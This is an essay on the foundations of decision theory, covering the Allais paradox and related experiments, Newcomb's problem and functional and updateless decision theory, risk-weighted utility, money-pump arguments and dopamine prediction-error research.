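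He also argued on that person's behalf that the value of a chance depends on what accompanies it. In Gamble 1, eleven of the hundred chances of $500,000 are part of a certainty. In Gamble 3, the same eleven chances stand alone, and the other 89 pay nothing. Savage's argument requires treating the eleven chances as interchangeable between the two gambles.

Later in 1952 Allais sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to his seminar in Paris. Decades later he reported that 46 per cent of the answers to this example broke the rule. He had chosen respondents for their sophistication, and critics mocked him for assuming that people who pass difficult exams are rational. Still, he and Savage both appealed to the judgement of a sensible person who has thought the matter through, though they disagreed about what that person would decide.

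### Testing the arguments on people

A few researchers tried to find out. Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the first of the experiments that Mongin recounts, in 1968, with 38 business people. He gave them written answers defending each side and then interviewed them, and they moved towards Savage's position during the interviews. But an experimenter who explains an argument in person may also be pressing people to accept it.

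The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky therefore dropped the interview in 1974. Their subjects first made Allais's two choices. Those who had obeyed expected utility then read an argument in Allais's style, and those who had violated it read one in Savage's style. Everyone chose again, and Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 chose Allais's way. In a second experiment, other subjects scored the two arguments before making any choice. Their scores tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices then clearly followed expected utility. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to derive the norms of rationality from people's considered judgements, since these people's judgements about the arguments conflicted with their choices between the gambles.

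Imaginary choices by twenty-nine people don't provide much evidence. A larger test, run online from the University of Osnabrück, had 147 subjects and paid each of them for one of their choices, picked at random. The gambles appeared as strips of 100 numbered tickets. In each of the two crucial pairs, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble the subject chose, so the sure-thing principle again required matching answers. Afterwards the subjects saw both pairs again, read an argument against their choices, and chose once more.

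| | Before the argument | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the sure-thing principle | 87 | 86 |
| Broke it | 60 | 61 |

The totals barely changed, but many individuals changed their choices. Of the 60 who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to following his principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to his pattern, which is to take the safer gamble in the first pair and the riskier one in the second. At the start, the people who broke the principle were split about evenly between that pattern and its reverse. At the end, 50 followed Allais's pattern and only 11 followed the reverse, which nobody seems to have a good argument for.

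Both arguments seem to persuade some people, and reflection seems to remove the violations nobody can defend while leaving Allais's in place. More people moved from Savage's principle to Allais's pattern (31) than moved the other way (16), but this is not quite a fair comparison of the two arguments, because fewer than half as many people started with Allais's pattern as with Savage's principle.

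Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a result more favourable to Savage in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked people which general principles they wanted their choices to follow before giving them any gambles. The sure-thing principle appealed to 83 per cent, and three-quarters of those people went on to break it. When the experimenters pointed out the conflict, 34 per cent of them changed their choices and 16 per cent gave up the principle. People may find the principle more attractive in general terms than when they see what following it would make them give up in a particular case.

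These results cannot show that the sure-thing principle is false. Some subjects may have misunderstood the argument, and others may have been too stubborn to change their choices. But the results would be decisive under a criterion proposed by the economist Itzhak Gilboa. As Dietrich and colleagues report it, a way of behaving is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after hearing it analyzed. By this standard, Savage's choice of Gamble 4 was irrational for him, but the same choice is rational for someone who hears his argument and still doesn't want to change it. This view is consistent, but anyone who holds it has given up the idea that the principle binds everyone.

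### Principles and judgements

Mongin compares Savage's procedure to reflective equilibrium, in which people justify principles and judgements by adjusting each to the other until they agree. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) when he asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that people drop a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this justification is circular but considered the circle virtuous.

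John Rawls gave the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to principles of justice. He started from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain. In a wider version, people also weigh rival principles and the arguments for them.

Savage gave up a judgement to keep his principle, while Allais did the reverse. Goodman's method permits either choice and does not guarantee that two careful people will reach the same conclusion. Savage did not regard his own adjustments as finished. In 1963 he wrote to the economist William Fellner that the assumptions in his book dissatisfied him in certain ways, though they were still almost the best he knew how to propose. A few weeks later he added that he hoped he would not be blind to a better system if one came along.

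If principles answer to people's judgements in this way, a theory of rationality can look like a theory of people. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen came close to saying so in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had been reporting that ordinary people reason badly, and Cohen asked what standard they were using. He held that the norms of reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases, and that psychologists have to rely on the same intuitions to describe people's underlying competence at reasoning. Cohen concluded that the norms and the competence must agree. Experiments can then reveal only lapses, caused by things like inattention or a lack of schooling, which no more show that the competence is faulty than a slip of the tongue shows that a speaker's grammar is wrong.

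Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already described an awkward case in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Many gamblers believe that a win is due after a long run of losses, and some still believe it after thinking it over. Stich and Nisbett even found the rule in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. Such people have brought their rule and their judgements into agreement, but the rule is still a bad one. Cohen could class their belief as a lapse, but he would then need a way to tell lapses from competence. If he used the mathematics of probability, intuition would no longer be the final standard.

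The gambler's rule is also easier to refute than Allais's choices. Anyone can record a few thousand spins of a roulette wheel and count how often a win follows a run of losses. No such record could show a prudent person that Gamble 4 was the wrong choice for them. In the Allais case, it is hard to name anything we could check a judgement against except further judgements, so Cohen's view is most plausible there.

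Even so, judgements can be evidence for a theory without being its subject. A mathematician checks a proof by judging whether each step is convincing, but number theory is not the study of what mathematicians find convincing. Someone could hold the same view of decision theory, but they would need an argument for it, and the best-known arguments of this kind are about logic.

### Laws of truth and habits of thought

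Psychologism is the view that the laws of logic or rationality describe how minds work. The logician Gottlob Frege attacked it in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). If mathematics depended on how people think, he wrote, a proof of Pythagoras' theorem might have to allow for the phosphorus content of the human brain. He thought his opponents had confused whether a statement is true with whether people think it is.

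The philosopher Edmund Husserl made the case at length in the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900). He criticised John Stuart Mill for tracing the law of contradiction to the fact that belief and disbelief are mutually exclusive mental states. Husserl objected that this is at best a rough generalisation from experience, with unclear conditions and probably some exceptions, since confused people do seem to believe contradictory things. The law that two contradictory statements cannot both be true has no exceptions. He also used the example of a calculating machine. Mechanics explains why its wheels turn as they do, while arithmetic determines whether the number it displays is correct. Husserl did accept that psychology could help with the practical side of thinking well, for instance by showing how to train people to avoid mistakes.

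These arguments succeed completely for the theorems of von Neumann and Savage. Even if every living person broke the sure-thing principle, anyone who obeyed all the postulates could still be described as maximising expected utility.

They protect the axioms less well than the laws of logic. Frege could appeal to truth as the standard for the laws of logic. A rule of inference is bad if it can lead from true statements to a false one, whatever anybody thinks of it. The sure-thing principle is a rule for preferences, and it is not obvious that preferences can be true or false. Savage wrote that in an important sense preferences cannot be in error, because they are entirely subjective, though he thought that in some subtler sense they can.

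Dietrich and colleagues set out two ways to understand preferences. The philosopher John Broome favours treating a preference as a judgement that one thing is better than another, and such a judgement could be mistaken. On this view the sure-thing principle can be right about something outside the person's attitudes, and Frege's distinction still applies. The other option is to treat a preference as a stronger desire for one thing than for another, which makes it much harder to do without psychology. It is then hard to see what could make the principle correct for everyone, if not some fact about what people, or agents in general, would want their desires to be like after reflection.

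W. V. Quine is the best-known critic of the attempt to keep psychology out of the theory of knowledge. In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), he argued that philosophers had failed to rebuild science on a foundation of pure sense experience. He proposed that they study how people actually get from the stimulation of their senses to their theories of the world, which would make the theory of knowledge part of psychology. In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988), Jaegwon Kim replied that this leaves out justification, which was the point of the subject. A psychologist can trace what causes a belief without finding out whether it was reasonable to hold it. Quine's later answer was that the normative part survives as a kind of engineering. If the aim is true belief or accurate prediction, scientists can find out which methods achieve it.

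Quine's answer works quite well for methods of forecasting the weather. It is less useful for the Allais choices, because an engineer needs to know the aim, and Allais and Savage were arguing about which preferences to have. A follower of Quine also wouldn't have to think that the relevant science is brain science. When Quine argued in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision, one of his examples came from physics. It was a proposal to give up a law of logic in order to simplify quantum mechanics.

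So Savage's method did use facts about at least one human mind. He consulted his taste, felt discomfort at a conflict and noticed a preference fade, and he expected readers to have similar experiences. But he got these facts by introspection, and the later experimenters got theirs by offering people gambles and arguments. A recording of Savage's neurons as he studied the ticket table might have helped explain why the table changed his mind. It could have counted for or against the sure-thing principle only if combined with some reason for trusting one of his reactions more than the other.

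### Von Neumann's neurons

Von Neumann knew a good deal about brain research, but he used it in designing computers rather than in decision theory. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had published a simplified model of the neuron as a switch, which fires when enough of its inputs are active and nothing inhibits it. They showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations. Von Neumann used the model in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), an early design for an electronic computer that stores its own program. He described the machine's circuits in terms of idealised neurons and noted that vacuum tubes could do the same job.

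Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the first edition of their book in 1944 and the second, with an appendix proving the utility theorem, in 1947. Between the two editions, von Neumann was using a model of the neuron to design a computer. He had the best formal account of nerve cells then available, but he saw no use for it in the axioms of choice.

Von Neumann returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), a set of lectures left unfinished at his death in 1957. Most of the book compares neurons with electronic components in size, speed and precision. Near the end, he suggested that the nervous system uses a language quite different from written mathematics, and that written mathematics may owe much of its form to historical accident. He did not propose that mathematicians wait to learn the brain's language before trusting their proofs.

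## How far has the formal method settled later disputes about rationality?

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had invented. It became one of the central problems of decision theory, so it is a fair test of how well axioms and proofs have worked since the founders' time.

A woman faces two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor studied her and put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and she knows all this.

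### One box or two

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. They weight each outcome by its probability given the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she should take one box. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this advice holds as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

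Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If q is her probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The dominance argument for taking both doesn't depend on q, because taking both leaves her $1,000 richer than taking one would, whether the opaque box is full or empty.

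Savage's theory does not settle the matter, because there are two ways to divide the problem into states.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

In the first table, taking both boxes pays more in each column. In the second, it pays more only if the prediction is wrong, which has a probability of 1 per cent, and the expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Savage assumed that a person's choice has no influence on which state is true, but his postulates don't determine whether "influence" means causing the state or being evidence about it. If it means causing, the first table is correct, because she cannot cause the box to be full. If it means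 being evidence, only the second table qualifies, because the predictor is equally likely to be right whatever she does.

Evidential and causal decision theory now each have a representation theorem. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derived the evidential rule from one set of axioms in the 1960s, and James Joyce derived the causal rule from another in 1999. Both theorems are sound, so the dispute is about which axioms to accept.

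Bourget and Chalmers questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the most recent large survey of the profession. Of those who gave a view on Newcomb's problem, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards one, and 31 per cent gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A further 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists are less divided. Of the 48 decision theorists, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 21 per cent favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field.

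This could mean that people who understand the arguments best find the causal argument stronger. But people who already find it convincing might be more likely to become decision theorists. People outside the field tend to favor taking one box. When Martin Gardner invited readers of *Scientific American* to send in their answers in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 who did so said they would take one box.

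Neal, a statistician, blames the lack of consensus after 57 years on the vagueness of the examples. He describes a predictor that someone with enough money could build today. It would sort people into categories, for instance by education and blood pressure, and predict whatever people in each category had usually done. Most traits differ slightly between groups, so it could beat chance. The details matter because the chooser must not be able to guess the prediction in advance. If the predictor's only question is whether she studies philosophy, and she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Even most evidential theorists would then take both boxes.

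Neal hopes everyone will see that in a concrete case of this kind, with the chooser suitably ignorant, the rational choice is to take both boxes. That seems doubtful, since he also thinks many people would take only one box even if the predictor were right 60 per cent of the time. For a nearly perfect predictor, he argues that even a causal theorist should take only one box. He reasons that such a predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that if the simulation is conscious, she cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may then be what causes the predictor to fill the box. This explanation of why both answers are tempting is clever, but it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness.

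Brain research might help somebody build a predictor, but a better predictor would not settle the dispute. Neal mentions a proposal to use electrical recordings from the scalp, which can supposedly detect a decision about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. He dismisses it because the person would have less than half a second to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. A scanner that worked an hour ahead would avoid that objection. However, both theories already imply a choice for a predictor of any accuracy, and a better scanner would only change the number used in the evidential calculation.

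### What Drescher and Yudkowsky proposed

Drescher and Yudkowsky, the other two writers mentioned in Dai's 2011 comment, both thought that a rational person takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. If the world is deterministic and the predictor is reliable, taking one box goes with that box containing a million, and he thought this link is enough to give someone a reason to act. He extended the idea to ethics. If other people reason much as I do, my decision to treat them well goes with their decisions to treat me well, even if they never learn what I did.

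Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a well-known problem for the evidential theory. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to get cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so the standard version of the evidential theory tells a person who would enjoy smoking to abstain, even though abstaining would not reduce the risk of cancer. Many philosophers thought that anyone who smokes in this case must also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the choice cannot change whether the person has the lesion or what the boxes contain.

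Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case differ even by a causal theorist's standards. She would sign a binding contract to take only one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because signing would cause the predictor to expect that choice and fill the box. But she would have no reason to sign a binding contract not to smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned this difference into a rule. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system can compute. Two calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has in effect a copy of the chooser's calculation. The chooser should therefore ask what would happen if the function she is computing had a different output. If its output were "both boxes", the predictor's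 copy would have had the same output and the box would probably be empty, so she takes only that box. A lesion does not compute this function, so she smokes.

Functional decision theory is a variant of updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009. Under most theories, people should update their beliefs on what they observe and then choose the best act. Dai's agent instead chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, by its expected value before any observation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives $10,000 to anyone it thinks would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and it asks for the $100. For a person who has updated on tails, paying only loses money. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so the updateless agent pays.

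### Schwarz's criticism

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they pay one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and rarely approaches those who won't. According to functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because it is too late for this victim to avoid being blackmailed.

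His example works only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily reliable. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the blackmailer mistakenly targets one refuser in a hundred. A policy of refusing then costs $10,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs at most $1, so a functional theorist should pay too. The theories give different advice only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than about one refuser in a million. This makes the advice easier to accept, though it doesn't answer the objection for the rare victim of a mistake.

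Schwarz also asked what it means to suppose that a function has a different output. If the function in fact yields "one box", the supposition that it yields "both boxes" is mathematically false, like the supposition that there is a largest prime. In a proof, such a supposition leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, if the function had yielded "both boxes", the opaque box would have been both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares need some other way to reason from impossible suppositions, and they list this as an open problem.

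A reader called artifax defended functional decision theory in the comments. Artifax argued that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, nobody who would refuse ever receives a threat, so the case in which refusing leads to ruin is impossible. If the blackmailer does make mistakes, such cases are rarer than those in which a reputation for refusing prevents blackmail, and people who follow the theory still do better overall. Schwarz replied that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He agreed that selfish people who follow the theory often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however it came about. He admitted he could not prove that his test was the right one.

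The two sides agree on nearly all the facts, including what the blackmailer knows, what the victim can still affect and how much each kind of person ends up with. A complete recording of the victim's brain would not settle the dispute, because they disagree about which comparison measures rationality. More recent formal work doesn't settle this either. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) introduces another rival, personal decision theory, and proves it optimal under certain assumptions. But the proof uses a measure of how well a population does when everyone in it has to follow the same theory, and Schwarz would presumably reject that measure.

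### Dai's second thoughts

In 2023 Dai was much less confident than one would expect from his 2011 comment. He suggested that it might have been better to present this line of work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Updateless decision theory had at first looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he was no longer sure that it was even on the right track. He listed seven problems, most of them wide open as far as he knew, and said that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

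One of them concerns a population of mostly updateless agents, with a few causal decision theorists whom nobody can identify. Pairs of agents meet at random, once each, and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if neither does, each gets $1,000. An agent who defects against a cooperator gets $1,001,000, and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose 90 per cent of the population are updateless. The updateless agents reason that they will all choose alike, so they cooperate, and each expects 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. The causal theorists defect, and each expects 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $901,000.

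The difference is small, but it weakens one of the main arguments for the new theories, that causal theorists would want to give up their own theory if they could. In this population they would not. One could reply that resembling people whom others trust is always an advantage, but Dai pointed out that nobody here is deceived, since everyone knows how many causal theorists there are. The problem already headed a list of open questions in *another attempt to explain udt*, a LessWrong thread from more than a decade earlier.

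Another problem on Dai's list is how the theory applies to people. An updateless agent can read its own program, so whether its decision matches another agent's is a precise mathematical question. Humans have no such access to themselves, so a voter who wonders how many others are reasoning as she is, and will therefore vote as she does, has no definite way to find out. If brain research showed in detail how people reach decisions, scientists could estimate how closely one person's reasoning matches another's. Someone who already accepted the theory could use that estimate, but it would not give anyone a reason to accept the theory.

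The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy was less pessimistic than Dai. She answered that her approach, infra-Bayesianism, had reduced the seven problems to two pieces of unfinished technical work, and that progress so far supported the intuition behind updateless decision theory. Dai thought there was a good chance that her approach would also get stuck, because in his experience new problems usually appear just when a philosophical solution seems close. Research on infra-Bayesianism continues. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that both causal and evidential theorists misdescribe the causal structure of Newcomb's problem.

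Drescher and Yudkowsky have a weaker record than von Neumann and Savage, because they identified a real difference between predictors and lesions but did not produce a theory that most specialists accept. Dai also came to doubt the theory he had built on similar ideas.

### Is independence a requirement?

Philosophers have also reopened the question of whether the founders' axioms are correct. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends people who choose as Allais did. She thinks that a person's utilities and probabilities leave something out, namely how much weight the person gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble compared with the better ones. For a gamble whose outcomes have utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, its risk-weighted expected utility is

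u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

The person is certain of getting at least u₁. The formula then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², so that an improvement with a one-in-two chance gets a weight of a quarter.

Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of 0.5 and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 1. Allais's four gambles then come out as follows.

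| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gamble 2: 10% $2,500,000, 89% $500,000 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| Gamble 3: 11% $500,000 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| Gamble 4: 10% $2,500,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

The cautious person picks Gambles 1 and 4, which no assignment of utilities could justify under the ordinary rule.

On Buchak's theory, it can be rational to turn down free information, as Savage's 100 tickets illustrate. Suppose this person has to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and someone offers to tell her for free whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven. If it is not, she gets $500,000 either way. If it is, she faces a choice between $500,000, worth 0.5 to her, and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, worth (10/11)², or about 0.83. She would take the chance. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing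 Gamble 2, which she now ranks below Gamble 1, so she would rather not know. Buchak accepts this implication, but her critics regard it as a good reason to keep the independence axiom, which rules such cases out.

A person who picks Gamble 1 may be misjudging the 1 per cent risk, or may judge it correctly and care a great deal about security. Buchak means r to represent only the concern for security. Evidence from neuroscience could perhaps help to tell the two apart, and a person who learned that she had misjudged the risk would have a reason to reconsider. But if she had judged it correctly, the evidence would not settle whether it is rationally permissible to care that much about security.

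### Money pumps

Savage could say only that circular preferences made him uncomfortable. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms leaves people worse off by their own standards. Suppose a collector prefers a landscape to a portrait, the portrait to a still life, and the still life to the landscape, and would pay more than $10 to swap any of them for one she prefers. A dealer could sell her three such swaps for $10 each, leaving her with the painting she started with and $30 less.

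A collector who foresees this can refuse to trade. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) includes a scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dealer offers the collector the landscape for $10. If she declines, she can have the portrait for free. If she declines that too, she can choose between the still life and the landscape, again for free.

She reasons backwards. At the last stage she would take the still life, which she prefers to the landscape. At the middle stage she would therefore take the portrait, which she prefers to the still life. So her first choice is really between the landscape for $10 and the portrait for nothing, and she pays the $10. She could have had the landscape free by declining twice.

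Causal decision theorists sometimes do something similar to what she does, though her preferences may seem irrational. Arif Ahmed invented a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected one box. After taking one box or both, the person must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

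| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Someone who trusts the predictor will later bet "right". But whatever the predictor expected, taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". Ahmed concludes that causal theorists cannot rely on dominance in the original problem if they ignore it for a sequence of choices.

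Schwarz answers in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* that people control only their present choices and should treat their later choices like another person's. A better plan is then irrelevant if they cannot carry it out through their present choice alone. If this defence works for the causal theorist, it seems to work for the collector too, because paying $10 was the best she could do at the first stage, given what she would do later.

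### Gaps in preferences

Completeness, the requirement that a person can compare any two options, has long been doubted. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. A botanist may have no preference between a university post at $41,000 a year and a job in a botanical garden. If she were indifferent between them, cutting the university salary to $40,000 would make her prefer the garden. But she may still have no preference, because the jobs are too different for $1,000 to settle the choice.

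Gustafsson argues that such gaps also expose people to loss. The botanist has the university post at $41,000 and swaps it for the garden job, since she does not prefer to keep it. She then swaps the garden job for the university post at $40,000, since she does not prefer to keep that either. She now has the same job she started with, for $1,000 a year less. Her preferences allowed both swaps, though she was not forced to make them.

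The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this argument in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). AI safety researchers often claim that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, because theorems show that any other agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it than another available to it. Thornley replied that no theorem establishes this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies anything about losses. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they require further assumptions. The botanist can protect herself by never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up the university post at $41,000, so she refuses it at $40,000 and stays at the garden. Her preferences are still incomplete, and she has lost nothing by her own standards.

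Gustafsson's argument depends on the principle that only the options still ahead should affect a choice. Thornley's policy violates this principle. Under the policy, a colleague at the garden who had exactly the botanist's preferences but never had the better offer would be allowed to accept the university post at $40,000, while the botanist would not, although both have the same two futures to choose from. Gustafsson finds it irrational to let a lost option make this difference. Thornley can answer that the policy does the botanist no harm and saves her from a loss, and that the money pump was supposed to be about such losses.

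Thornley seems to have the stronger argument here. If the reason to complete one's preferences is to avoid losses, that reason disappears when a policy avoids the losses and leaves the preferences incomplete. Anyone who still insists that the past is irrelevant needs a separate argument. Brain scans could not show whether the job the botanist gave up ought to count. They might show whether she lacks a preference or has a weak one she hasn't noticed, though offering her different salaries would be a cheaper way to find out.

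## Has neuroscience changed the theory of rational choice?

Ramsey, von Neumann and Savage measured utilities by asking which bets a person would take. Since the 1990s, researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains assign value and choose, have used electrodes and scanners to look for similar quantities in the brain. Their best-known result concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain cells in the midbrain release into regions involved in motivation and planning.

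### Dopamine and prediction errors

Scientists had long connected dopamine with reward, partly because rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that carry it, often in preference to food. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, made a more specific proposal. They argued that the firing of dopamine cells follows a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted before. In symbols,

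δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward at this moment, V(now) is the total reward the animal was expecting from this moment on, and V(next) is the total it expects from the next moment on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means things have gone better than the animal expected, so it should raise its earlier prediction.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice with a value of 1 always follows. Let γ be 1, and treat the wait for the juice as a single step. The animal expects nothing before the light comes on. Its prediction while the light is on, V, starts at 0, and after each trial it adds half of the error at the juice to V. The error is 0 + V − 0 when the light comes on and 1 + 0 − V when the juice arrives.

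| | V | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The recordings that Schultz and colleagues reviewed show this pattern. A monkey received fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of its dopamine cells fired a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired below their normal rate at exactly the time the juice should have come. Puffs of air and drops of salty water did not produce the same bursts, so the cells did not respond this way to every surprise.

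The equation was developed before it was matched to dopamine. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin found that if a rat has learned that a light predicts an electric shock, and a noise then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the noise. The light already predicts the shock, so there is no error to learn from. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule for learning. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to predictions that change from moment to moment. Their version, temporal difference learning, became a standard method for training software. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) then applied it to dopamine recordings and used it to predict how people would choose in a simple card game.

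This history mostly supports Dai. Neuroscientists could recognise a prediction error in the recordings because other people had already worked out what one would look like. But Sutton and Barto started from experiments on how animals learn, rather than from axioms about rational preference, as Savage had. So the history also shows that descriptive research can suggest a good method of prediction, even if the research isn't about brains.

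### The challenge to the dopamine theory

The match between dopamine and prediction errors is less secure than it seemed in 1997. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports eleven tests on mice. The tests measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region where the evidence for prediction errors had been especially strong.

In one test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, once every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine follows prediction errors, the dopamine response to the drops should be largest at the start and shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. In every mouse, it grew instead. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so it is hard to argue that they had to learn that sugar was good. In another test, the researchers lengthened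 the wait between a tone and the sugar from 3 seconds to 9. A later reward is worth less, so the response to the tone should have fallen. The mice soon learned the new delay, but the response did not change significantly.

Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back when a reward arrives and checking whether a cue has come before rewards more often than chance would explain. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They admitted that they could not rule out every version of temporal difference learning, because modellers are free to choose how the animal divides its experience into states.

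In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, a defender of the older theory replied that Jeong and colleagues had tested only simple versions of it. He pointed to an earlier experiment that suddenly moved mice nearer to or further from a reward in virtual reality. Dopamine briefly rose after a move forward and fell after a move back, as one would expect if dopamine depends on the change from V(now) to V(next). He said that ANCCR did not reproduce this result.

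Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, made a more direct comparison. They taught mice that water followed a certain odour 75 per cent of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same amount of extra water after a different odour. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed the first odour, so a model that works backwards from rewards to what preceded them can't easily explain a difference between the groups. But the mice that got unannounced water licked less in response to the first odour, while the others licked about as much as before. Dopamine responses to that odour also fell further in the mice that got unannounced water.

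Temporal difference learning can explain this if the model includes the time between trials. A mouse that gets unannounced water comes to expect some water even without an odour, so V(now) is higher just before the odour arrives, and the odour is less of an improvement. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the result to reaffirm the older theory.

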